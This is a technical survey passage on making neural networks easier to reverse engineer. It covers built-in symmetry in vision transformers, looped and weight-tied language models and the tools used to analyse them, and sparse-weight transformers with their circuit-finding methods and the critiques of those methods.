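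The table compares vision transformers of two sizes, ViT-L with 304 million parameters and ViT-H with 632 million, trained on ImageNet. Arithmetic is given in billions of FLOPs per image.

| Built-in symmetry | ViT-L accuracy (%) | ViT-L arithmetic | ViT-H accuracy (%) | ViT-H arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 62 | 84.6 | 168 |
| Mirror, all layers | 83.4 | 32 | 84.4 | 87 |
| Mirror, first half | 84.5 | 47 | 85.0 | 128 |
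| Turns and mirror, invariant | 84.0 | 38 | 84.7 | 104 |
| Turns and mirror, hybrid | 84.5 | 38 | 85.0 | 102 |

The accuracy loss from full mirror symmetry shrank as networks grew, from 0.9 points in a transformer with 87 million parameters to 0.2 points in ViT-H. In ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, it fell from 2.9 points to zero. The smallest mirror-symmetric transformer failed to train. Bökman and colleagues suggest that the training settings, which other researchers had chosen for ordinary networks, were too restrictive for the small symmetric networks, which had only half as many weights as the ordinary ones. They trained each network once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance.

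One could also halve a network's arithmetic by making it smaller. Interpolating between the two ordinary transformers suggests that one with 87 billion FLOPs per image would score about 84.3 per cent, almost the same as the mirror-symmetric ViT-H. Full mirror symmetry is therefore roughly as good a use of compute as an ordinary network. The hybrid with eight symmetries scored 85.0 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent estimated by the same method for an ordinary network with as much arithmetic.

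The constraint itself seems to contribute to accuracy. When Nordström and colleagues removed it from the first layer of a smaller hybrid but kept the same pattern of zero weights in the other layers, accuracy fell from 83.0 to 82.4 per cent.

The eight-symmetry versions of ViT-H needed about 40 per cent fewer FLOPs but processed only about 15 per cent more images per second, because narrow layers spend much of their time moving data. In wider layers, the speedup is closer to what the FLOP reduction would allow. In a test of single layers, an eight-symmetry layer was 2.6 times as fast as an ordinary layer at 1,024 inputs and 4.6 times as fast at 8,192, though no model trained in the study was that wide.

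### Approximate symmetry as a compromise

The hybrid's extra accuracy comes with more sensitivity to rotation. Randomly rotating the test images lowered the hybrid ViT-H's accuracy by 13.4 points, slightly more than the ordinary network's 12.6, while the invariant version lost none. ImageNet photographs are upright, so a network that can use orientation does better on them and worse when they are rotated.

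The hybrid's symmetry is exact in some layers and missing in others. A designer can instead make the whole network approximately symmetric, for example with a penalty like the one Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used, or let training produce whatever symmetry is useful. Because ordinary networks can learn so much equivariance from data, Gruver and colleagues conclude that designers can be more selective about building symmetry in, particularly when the data is only approximately symmetric.

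Bökman and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if networks learn the symmetry anyway, building it in restricts them little and saves arithmetic. Suppose that mirroring an image multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix A. Mirroring twice restores the image, so A² = I, the identity matrix. With suitable axes, each coordinate then either stays the same or changes sign when the image is mirrored. These are the two kinds of feature that their network stores as sums and differences. The argument holds only to the extent that the learned symmetry is exact. Their design also has equal numbers of both kinds, whereas ordinary classifiers often learn more features that stay the same.

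The difference between exact and approximate symmetry matters more for reverse engineering than for accuracy. With exact symmetry, an explanation of one template covers every copy. Suppose the two direct connections in the earlier example have weights of 3.1 and 2.9. The analyst can describe them as a symmetric layer with weights of 3, plus a correction of 0.1 and −0.1. For the input (5, 2), the correction changes the output from (17, 11) to (17.5, 10.8). Later layers might suppress this difference or amplify it, so the analyst has to check each copy or accept an incomplete explanation.

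A penalty on the network's output gives even less assurance, because it doesn't directly require neurons to come in copies. Shahverdi and colleagues proved that a symmetric function implies symmetric layers, but only for certain kinds of network and only when the symmetry is exact.

Building symmetry into half the layers reduces the number of parts to understand only in those layers. ViT-H has 32 MLP layers with 5,120 neurons each, or 163,840 in total. In the eight-symmetry versions, the neurons in each of the first 16 layers reduce to 640 templates. That leaves 10,240 templates and 81,920 separate neurons to understand, which is 44 per cent fewer parts, compared with 87.5 per cent fewer if every layer had the symmetry. The real saving would be smaller if the ordinary ViT-H had already learned some neurons that were rotated or mirrored copies of others.

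### Is an equivariant network easier to interpret?

No published study appears to have measured whether an equivariant network takes less effort to interpret than an ordinary one of equal accuracy. The scaling studies measure loss, accuracy and compute, and the equivariant network that Olah and colleagues trained in 2020 was too inaccurate for a fair comparison. The claim that built-in symmetry reduces the work of interpretation is still based on counting templates.

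The closest experiments change the tool instead of the network. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate feature for each orientation of the same object. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders to find the same features in an image however it was turned. A separate matrix M describes how a quarter turn changes the network's activations:

activations for the turned image ≈ M × activations for the original

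Two quarter turns correspond to M², and so on. For reflections, they learned a second matrix.

They tested this on several existing networks. In a small convolutional network trained on images of simple shapes, M explained 99.3 per cent of the variation in the activations for rotated images, while the assumption that rotation leaves activations unchanged explained only 17.6 per cent. For a network trained on images of blood cells, the figures were 88.3 and 77.7 per cent. One matrix can describe much of what rotation does inside an ordinary network, but individual neurons need not be copies of one another.

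Erdogan and Lucic then trained simple classifiers on the output of each autoencoder to recognise shapes, types of galaxy and types of blood cell. The symmetric autoencoders gave the most accurate classifiers, even compared with ordinary autoencoders with four times as many features. On the galaxy and blood cell images, the symmetric autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately than ordinary ones, so choosing an autoencoder by reconstruction error could have favoured the less useful one.

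This is evidence that knowing about a symmetry helps an analyst find useful features. Every comparison was between autoencoders trained on the same network, so the results don't show whether building the symmetry into the network helps. Classifier accuracy also doesn't measure how long a person would need to understand the features. Built-in symmetry would save at least one step, because the design of an equivariant network determines M exactly, so nobody has to learn it from data.

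Researchers can probably now test directly whether built-in symmetry makes a network easier to reverse engineer. The ordinary ViT-H and its invariant counterpart were trained on the same images with the same settings, and their accuracies differ by only 0.1 points. Researchers could ask analysts to explain the same behaviour in both networks, then compare how long the explanations took and how well they predicted each network's responses to new images.

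## Reusing the same weights across layers and embeddings (2016–2026)

A group convolution ties weights because a rotated image needs rotated detectors. Designers of language models also tie weights where the data has no such symmetry, often to save memory. Some models apply the same layers several times in a row, and some use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token. Both methods leave fewer weights to read, but the shared weights don't necessarily have the same meaning everywhere the model uses them.

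### One block used eight times

A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the basic design in three steps:

h₀ = P(x), then hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ) on each pass, then y = G(h_R)

P turns the input x into a starting state, F is the shared block, and G turns the state after R passes into a prediction. If F has two layers and the model applies it eight times, each token goes through 16 layers of computation. The analyst has only two layers of weights to read but still has to explain the activations from all 16.

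In a network equivariant to quarter turns, turning the image moves activity from one copy of a detector to the next, so an explanation of one copy covers the others. Looping provides no such rule, because the only known relation between the states before and after a pass is F itself, which the analyst is trying to understand.

For example, suppose the state contains a number x between 0 and 100 and a flag s that is either 0 or 1. Part of the block computes

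x′ = x + ReLU(x − 100s)

This doubles x when the flag is 0 and leaves x the same when the flag is 1, because the ReLU then outputs zero. Suppose another part of the block sets the flag to 1 once x reaches 8. If x starts at 1, it doubles for three passes, to 2, 4 and 8, and then stays at 8 for the other five. If x starts at 3, it doubles twice, to 6 and 12, and stays at 12 for the other six. The same weights can therefore double x or leave it unchanged, and the input determines when the block switches from one to the other.

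Trained networks can behave like this too. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small transformers on a puzzle in which arrows connect dots and the model must name the dot eight arrows from the start. One model applied a two-layer block eight times, and its training rewarded only the final answer. The researchers decoded a prediction after every pass. The prediction moved mainly one dot per pass in some cases and two in others. A model with only six passes moved at irregular speeds. The predictions eventually settled on the answer, even when the researchers ran extra passes.

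### What looping costs

*ALBERT* (2019) describes an early language model that used one set of weights for all its layers. Sharing the weights lowered the average test score by 1.5 points with small embeddings and 2.5 points with larger ones, compared with giving each layer its own weights. Most of the drop came from sharing the MLP weights. Sharing only the attention weights raised the score by 0.1 points with small embeddings and lowered it by 0.7 points with larger ones.

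Two larger looped models appeared in 2025. Huginn, by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, has 3.5 billion parameters. It repeats a block of four layers, with two ordinary layers before the block and two after it. The number of passes varied during training and averaged 32, and the block receives the prompt again on every pass. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, which runs its entire stack of layers four times. Its designers started with eight passes but halved the number because training was unstable.

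Ouro does very well against ordinary models with a similar number of parameters:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) | School maths, GSM8K (%) | Harder maths, MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4 | 67.4 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 | 4.0 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 59.6 |

However, four passes through Ouro take about as much arithmetic per token as one pass through an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters. The models were also trained on different data, and the later stages of Ouro's training included a lot of mathematics and worked answers. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from looping.

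Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made a fairer comparison. They trained 116 models on the same kind of text, with one, two, four or eight passes. Every model applied 20 layers to each token, so models of the same width needed about the same arithmetic, but those with more passes had fewer weights. The researchers fitted one law to all the results:

L = E + A / (N₁ + r^φ N₂)^α + B / D^β

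L is the loss, N₁ is the number of weights used once, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, r is the number of passes and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants. Repeating a block r times would be as good as having r separate blocks if φ were 1, and would add nothing if φ were 0.

The result was 0.46. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, four passes through one block are equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks. A model with 410 million parameters and four passes performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. At equal compute, the models with four passes had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than that of ordinary models. The gap was still 0.06 nats in a test with about 20 times as much compute.

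Better designs can reduce this disadvantage. Carrying two parallel residual streams from one pass to the next raised φ to 0.65. Looping may also help more with reasoning than with predicting text. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), extra passes improved accuracy on simple reasoning tasks 1.19 times as much as extra layers with their own weights did. But Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on reasoning tasks.

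### Do the usual tools still work?

The logit lens is a common tool for studying transformers. It multiplies the residual stream partway through a model by the unembedding matrix to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In ordinary transformers, this often reveals a rough early prediction that gradually improves over later layers.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the logit lens on Huginn with small arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. They also tested a "coda lens", which sends the stream through Huginn's last two layers before decoding it. The two lenses gave conflicting results. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. After the first layer, the logit lens produced many digits, while the coda lens produced words such as "answer". An analyst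 therefore has to check which lens works at each layer. The researchers suggest that the fourth layer is unusual because its output has to serve both the next pass and the final layers.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested a newer tool that translates a layer's activity into words. The Jacobian lens measures how small changes at that layer affect a later one, averages this effect over many prompts, and uses the average to make the translation. When Ouro was given a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens produced "Italy" during the second pass, although the word was not in the prompt. But the lens failed when it had to translate activity from one pass into the next.

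Wang and Reid attribute this failure to Ouro's training, which rewards good predictions at the end of every pass. Each pass therefore converts its results into a form suited to predicting tokens, and the next pass has to work out concepts such as "Italy" again. Huginn's training does not do this, and the lens worked across about two of its passes.

Weight sharing did save some work, because an analyst can fit a lens to one pass and reuse it on others. Lenses fitted separately to two passes of Huginn were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. In Ouro, lenses for the same position in different passes had an average similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.716 for different positions. The block's responses to small changes therefore can't be completely different from pass to pass. However, the lens describes only an average response, which can stay the same while the block works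 on different information.

Editing a looped model's activity is harder. If a researcher removes a concept from Ouro during one pass, the next pass tends to rebuild it, so the researcher must repeat the edit on every remaining pass. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that swapping a single layer did more damage to a fully looped model than to the other models tested. Giving the looped model separate first and last layers made it as robust to swaps as one of those other models.

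### Do passes have fixed roles?

If every pass did the same job, an analyst could explain one and skip the rest. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, looked for such repetition in four models. In Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops, each layer's activity soon settled near its own value and hardly changed from pass to pass, so these models repeated the same cycle. Their attention patterns settled too. Except in Huginn, each cycle resembled the stages that an ordinary transformer goes through from its early layers to its late ones.

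Ouro also repeated such stages during the four passes it was trained for, but its activity never settled. With more passes, the layers' behaviour drifted.

One likely reason is that the other three models receive the prompt again on every pass. A simplified pass shows why this matters:

x′ = ρx + b

Here x is the state, b is the contribution from the prompt, and ρ is the share of the old state that the model keeps. If b is 3, ρ is 0.25 and x starts at 0, the state goes to 3, then 3.75, then 3.94, and approaches 4. If ρ is 1, it goes to 3, 6, 9 and keeps growing. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with different values of ρ. The model with ρ = 0.25 kept the same stages for up to 128 passes, while the model with ρ = 1 drifted and became worse at predicting text. How a model normalises its activity also affects stability. In untrained models with Ouro's arrangement, supplying the prompt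 again did not improve stability.

A stable cycle makes later passes easier to explain, but it may also mean that they contribute little. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models. In six of them, 76 to 89 per cent of the tokens in an answer had reached their final prediction after the first pass. When the smaller Ouro model ran for six passes instead of four, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 60.5 to 58.0 per cent.

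The same researchers tested whether attention heads change roles. They used eight statistics to describe where each head attends, then compared how much these changed between passes with how much they differed between heads. A score of 0 means a fixed role, and 1 means no lasting role. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.44, so a description of a head on one pass is a reasonable guide to its behavior on the others. However, they tested only the last layer of each block, and Olszowiec and colleagues cite a study of looped image transformers whose heads did switch roles.

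Passes can also differ in what they contribute. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) tests a four-pass language model with two versions of its shared block, one trained for longer than the other, and varies which version runs on each pass. On school maths problems, using the longer-trained block only on passes two to four gave 97 per cent of the improvement from using it on all four. Using it only on the first pass made almost no net difference, correcting 39 answers and spoiling 38.

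The clearest evidence that shared weights can do different jobs comes from the dot puzzle. Wu and colleagues froze a trained model and added one extra pass, before which they adjusted the state with a separately trained linear map. With the same weights, one map made the block move one dot further, with 99.6 per cent accuracy, and another made it move two dots, with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

They then copied attention patterns between the two kinds of run in three trained models. Putting the two-step patterns into one-step runs raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1 to 65.9 per cent. The state therefore determines what the block does largely by changing where its heads attend. This is compatible with the stable heads in language models, because a head could keep the same general behaviour while attending to a different token.

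Training can make the passes more alike. When Wu and colleagues rewarded the model for naming the correct dot after every pass, it learned to move one dot at a time and kept doing so on an extra pass, whereas models trained only on the final answer stayed where they were. But this method requires knowing the correct intermediate steps, which is rarely possible with ordinary text.

### Can people still follow the reasoning?

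Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. People can read this text, although it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. A looped model can do some of its reasoning in its activations instead, which people can't read directly.

Lu and colleagues looked for hidden steps by asking Huginn to answer sums immediately. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, step-by-step reasoning should make 6 a likely prediction first and 7 later. In the 67 questions they studied, all of which Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate and final answers both became likely within the first few passes. The final answer was usually more likely, though the order briefly reversed around the sixth pass in most examples. This is weak evidence against hidden reasoning, because Huginn answered only 19 per cent of such sums correctly and the lenses may have missed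 some steps.

Extra passes were also a poor substitute for written reasoning in Huginn. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 3.1 per cent with four passes to 4.9 per cent with 32, then levelled off. With written reasoning, it reached 24.9 per cent by the strict scoring method.

Wang and Reid found clearer steps in Ouro. On the boot riddle, the lens showed "footwear" and "shoe" on the first pass, before "Italy". For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared from the second pass, but the answer settled only on the fourth. These examples show that researchers can sometimes follow hidden reasoning, but there are too few to tell how often.

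Zhu and colleagues argue that looping makes reasoning more faithful, because Ouro's intermediate results agree with its final outputs more closely than written reasoning does. But this agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. If most tokens reach their final prediction on the first pass, as Olszowiec and colleagues found, later predictions will agree with the output even when the later passes do little reasoning.

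A looped transformer hides no more steps than an ordinary one of the same depth, but it can be very deep with few parameters. The larger Ouro model has 2.6 billion parameters and applies 192 layers to each token. The ordinary model that Wang and Reid used for comparison has 27 billion parameters and only 64 layers.

### One matrix for input and output

A transformer's embedding matrix W_E and unembedding matrix W_U each contain one vector for every token. Many models use the same numbers for both:

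W_U = W_Eᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. According to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, two groups introduced this in papers published in 2017. It reduced the number of parameters and improved the predictions of recurrent networks, the main language models before transformers.

Tying the embedding and unembedding weights limits how the current token can directly affect the scores for the next one. The current token's embedding is still part of the residual stream at the end, so it contributes directly to those scores. Ignoring the final LayerNorm, this contribution is W_E W_U, a matrix with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. In an untied model, the matrix can help represent which tokens tend to follow which, for example by giving "York" a high score after "New" and "New"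 a low score after "York". Tying makes the matrix symmetric, so these two scores must be equal.

In a tied model, the matrix becomes W_E W_Eᵀ. The score for token j after token i is the dot product of their embeddings, eᵢ·eⱼ, which equals eⱼ·eᵢ. The matrix is therefore symmetric, so "York" after "New" gets the same direct score as "New" after "York".

The direct path also favours repetition. A token's score for itself is the squared length of its embedding, and for any two tokens

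2eᵢ·eⱼ ≤ |eᵢ|² + |eⱼ|²

so at least one of them scores itself at least as highly as it scores the other. Suppose the embedding of "New" is (1, 2) and that of "York" is (2, 1):

| Current token | Direct score for "New" | Direct score for "York" |
|---|---|---|
| New | 5 | 4 |
| York | 4 | 5 |

Without other layers, this model would score "New" above "York" after "New". An MLP neuron could correct this by firing on "New" and adding (2, −2) to the stream, making it (3, 0). "New" would then score 3 and "York" would score 6. Making "New" less likely after "York" would require another correction.

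Tying may add interpretive work here. An analyst can look for simple word pairs in the product of two matrices in an untied model, but in a tied model they must also find the corrections, which may involve several neurons and attention heads. The amount of extra work is unclear, because the MLP layers of untied models can represent word pairs too.

The two uses of the matrix also conflict during training. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. After alignment with a linear map, the tied matrix had a similarity of 0.72 to the untied model's output matrix, but only 0.53 to its input matrix. Early in training, the matrix receives much larger corrections through its output role than through its input role. Increasing the input corrections reduced the imbalance.

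The first layers of a tied model therefore start with vectors better suited to scoring tokens than to representing them. The researchers trained a linear translator to predict each model's final output from the activity at each layer. At the input, the translator's error was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the untied one, and the gap narrowed in later layers. This is consistent with the tied model's early layers doing extra correction, but the two models were also trained on different versions of a dataset.

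Tying saves proportionally less as models grow. In the Pythia models, the embedding and unembedding matrices make up 73 per cent of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter version but only 9 per cent in the 2.8-billion version. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the smaller models that still tie the matrices, and DeepSeek-V3 among the large ones that don't. Qwen3 ties them in versions with up to 4 billion parameters but not in those with 8 billion or more. Interpretability researchers still have to account for the symmetric direct path in many small models, including GPT-2.

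## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero (2025–2026)

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, summarizes the idea as using many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. A looped model has fewer distinct weights to read, but each of its neurons still has hundreds or thousands of connections.

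Having few nonzero weights discourages superposition. A neuron needs ten weights to read a feature spread across ten channels (single numbers in the residual stream), but only one to read a feature stored in a single channel. Sparse weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream's basis would turn a few nonzero weights into many.

### Training with few connections

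The models have the same basic design as GPT-2 and learned from Python code written by other OpenAI models. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if they keep two weights in a matrix containing 0.80, −0.06, 0.05 and 0.01, the last two become zero. If the next step changes the weights to 0.80, −0.02, 0.03 and 0, they keep the third weight and set the second to zero. A deleted connection can therefore come back, so training can still change which neurons are connected.

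All the weights can be nonzero at first. The number allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models.

The researchers also made the activations mildly sparse. At each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, the model keeps only the quarter of activations furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Making activations much sparser worsened the tradeoff between performance and circuit size.

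One part of the model stays dense, a table that scores each possible next token based only on the current token. Anyone can read such a table, and with it the sparse layers don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

### Finding the smallest circuit

In each of the 20 test tasks, the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, a variable starts as either a set or a string, and the model chooses between ".add" and "+=" when the variable appears again. In another, it chooses between "in" and a colon, depending on whether a loop began with "for" or "while".

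In the search for a circuit, a node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

The search gives every node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. A node with a positive number works normally, and any other node stays frozen at its average activation over the training data. The search then tries to minimise

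task loss + c × (number of working nodes)

where c sets how much each extra node costs. Since switching a node on or off is abrupt, there is no slope to guide the search, so the researchers borrow the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. They then look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right token. They ran the search 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good settings.

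### How the model closes a string

The circuit for choosing the right closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine edges. The embeddings of opening double and single quotes write to separate residual channels, and two MLP neurons read from these channels. One neuron supplies an attention head's key, which marks the opening quote, and the other supplies the value, which indicates whether the quote is single or double. The head's query is about the same at every token, so the head always attends to an opening quote.

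A made-up example shows why one key channel is enough. Suppose the query is 4, and the key is 2 at the opening quote and 0 at the 20 other tokens. The scores are 8 and 0, so softmax gives the quote e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or 99.3 per cent, of the head's attention. If the value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.99 or −0.99.

Gao and colleagues tested the claim about the query by fixing it at a constant. This raised the model's loss on its training data by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 nats when they set the query to zero. The constant is therefore a good approximation, although the query's slight variation does affect the loss.

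The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit. This made the researchers hopeful that someone could have found the circuit from the weights alone, without starting from a task. They were less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand.

### A circuit whose mistakes the researchers could predict

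In the bracket task, the model has to close a list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". One attention head detects opening brackets. Its query is close to zero, so it attends equally to every token and outputs the average of its bracket detector over the text so far. This average indicates nesting depth. A second head makes "]]" more likely if the average is above a threshold.

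Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. The model correctly classifies a flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens (an average of 0.05) and a nested list with two in 20 (0.10). But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat list. If a comment before a flat list contains a stray opening bracket, making two in 25 tokens, the average rises to 0.08, and the model should mistake the list for a nested one.

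The researchers predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the model made them. They tested long lists on the complete model, not just the circuit, so deleting nodes can't have caused the result. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use a similar average, but this result alone doesn't prove it.

Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit, partly by hand, to seven nodes and four edges. They removed parts that seemed redundant and scaled up others to compensate, a step they warn can hide superposition. The six channels they interpreted have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217.

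The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. When the code creates the variable, one head copies its name to the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type forward. The researchers described this explanation more cautiously, as what they believe the model does.

### How much smaller the circuits are

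Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on the training data. The gap was similar whichever task loss the researchers required. When they froze the nodes in a circuit and left the rest of the model running, the model performed badly on the task, so it does depend on those nodes.

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons and 10,000 nonzero weights has an average of ten nonzero weights per neuron. Doubling the inputs and neurons reduces the average to five, but the 10,000 weights can now be placed in four million positions instead of one million, which allows more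 possible arrangements.

Training for longer is less helpful. It lowered the loss, but usually made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic risk to the approach, that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Even a perfectly sparse model would then have huge circuits.

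### Why the zeros don't save compute

Models with one nonzero weight in 1,000 need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary ones, partly because of the design of current chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units designed for dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in its other units, which can handle scattered weights. The researchers found that using the other units is faster only when less than about 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero.

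Even then, much of the training remains dense. The method calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide whether a deleted connection should come back. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight. Attempts to store only the most important averages made training noticeably worse.

Some of the extra compute is due to the current method and could be reduced. For example, many neurons stop working during training, and better ways of restarting them would waste less compute. But the researchers expect some of the inefficiency to be permanent, because even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to send each one to the right place.

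### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models might help explain ordinary models even if they need too much compute to replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with "bridges". Before each attention or MLP layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part translates them back. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the features are also activations that the sparse model uses in its own computation.

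Training rewards accurate translation. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of mixtures of the two models. In each mixture, one model runs up to some layer, the bridge translates its activations, and the other model finishes the computation. Training on these mixtures pushes the sparse model to compute similar things to the dense model at similar depths, instead of just reaching the same answers.

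The researchers then tried to edit the dense model using nodes they found in the sparse one. In a four-layer sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes single from double quotes. They gave the models a string that began with a double quote, changed the channel to the value it would have for a single quote, and sent the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second edit, to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

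These experiments show that the sparse model's features can correspond to something the dense model uses. But the researchers chose both nodes by hand, both models were tiny, and changing an output is much easier than explaining how a dense model produces it. To go further, Gao and colleagues propose building sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and looking for patterns that also appear in larger models. They also propose bridging a sparse model to a leading model on only a narrow set of texts, such as ones involving deception.

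### Can the search invent a circuit?

Drori repeated the main experiment with models trained on short stories in English. The sparse models again had smaller circuits for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and for choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two names. In a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model, and the difference was smaller than in the other two tasks.

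Drori then compared the circuits with the models they came from. Besides the problem of the 30-node circuit for a nonsense task, circuits for sensible tasks were sometimes wrong. For example, the attention head that mattered most for "he" and "she" focused on the name in the original model, but attended equally to every token in the circuit. It worked there only because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive except at names.

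Some nodes even had different meanings in the circuit and the full model. One responded positively to male names in the full model, but negatively to female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from other sentences only in the circuit. Someone who interpreted these nodes from the circuit would describe the full model incorrectly.

In the two-name task, a circuit must choose the pronoun that refers to the first person named, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". It can do this by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Both rules work whenever the two people have different genders, and Drori ran the search only on such sentences. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required loss. Many of these found only the second rule, which gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender. The full model gets 81 per cent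 of those same-gender sentences right, so it can't be relying on that rule.

Deleting nodes can create such behaviour because nodes often cancel one another out. Suppose that after a woman's name, three nodes change the score for the word "when" by +5, −3 and −2. In the full model these changes add up to zero, so the name has no effect. If the search keeps the first node and freezes the others, the name raises the score by 5. LayerNorm can make this worse because it amplifies the few signals that remain. When Drori prevented this amplification, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

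Unlike the original search, Drori's set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average activation, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The results therefore don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong, and the bracket circuit's correct predictions are good evidence for that circuit. They do show that a small circuit with a low loss can still be unfaithful, which is a fault of the search and not necessarily of sparse training.

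Gao and colleagues had already conceded that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. Their circuits did much worse on a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other texts. The choice of replacement values also matters in ordinary models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way of training ordinary models so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. The method finds circuits by replacing deleted signals with those from a different prompt. When the researchers used averages instead, one circuit for a code documentation task scored zero, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 92 per cent.

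### Random and adversarial deletion

One proposed remedy is to test the circuit with different combinations of the other nodes switched on and off, instead of deleting them all at once. If those nodes don't matter, the output should stay about the same for every combination. In the example with contributions of +5, −3 and −2, keeping the first node and switching the others on and off gives totals of 5, 2, 3 and 0. The circuit fails the test because the output depends on nodes outside it. The test can choose combinations at random or use an adversary to search for the most damaging one.

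Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built such a test into a method for analysing ordinary models. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts and learn which parts matter for each token. The parts that don't matter must be removable in any combination. This requirement also prevents the method from using many narrow parts in place of a few general ones, because the unused parts would together produce a wrong answer when an adversary switched them back on. When the researchers allowed more parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while in the related tools they compared, it grew almost in proportion to the number allowed.

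Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a 67-million-parameter model. The adversary seemed important for identifying the parts that affected an output. They argue that this casts doubt on most other methods of finding circuits.

The decomposition withstands only a weak attack. Goodfire, the company that published the work, reports that the decomposed model's predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 nats after the adversary took 20 steps to improve its attack, and by 25.3 nats after 160. Setting all the weight matrices to zero produced a difference of 67.2 nats. Complete resistance isn't necessarily the goal. A powerful enough adversary could also break a faithful explanation by combining many tiny effects that normally cancel out, so researchers still have to decide how strong the test should be.

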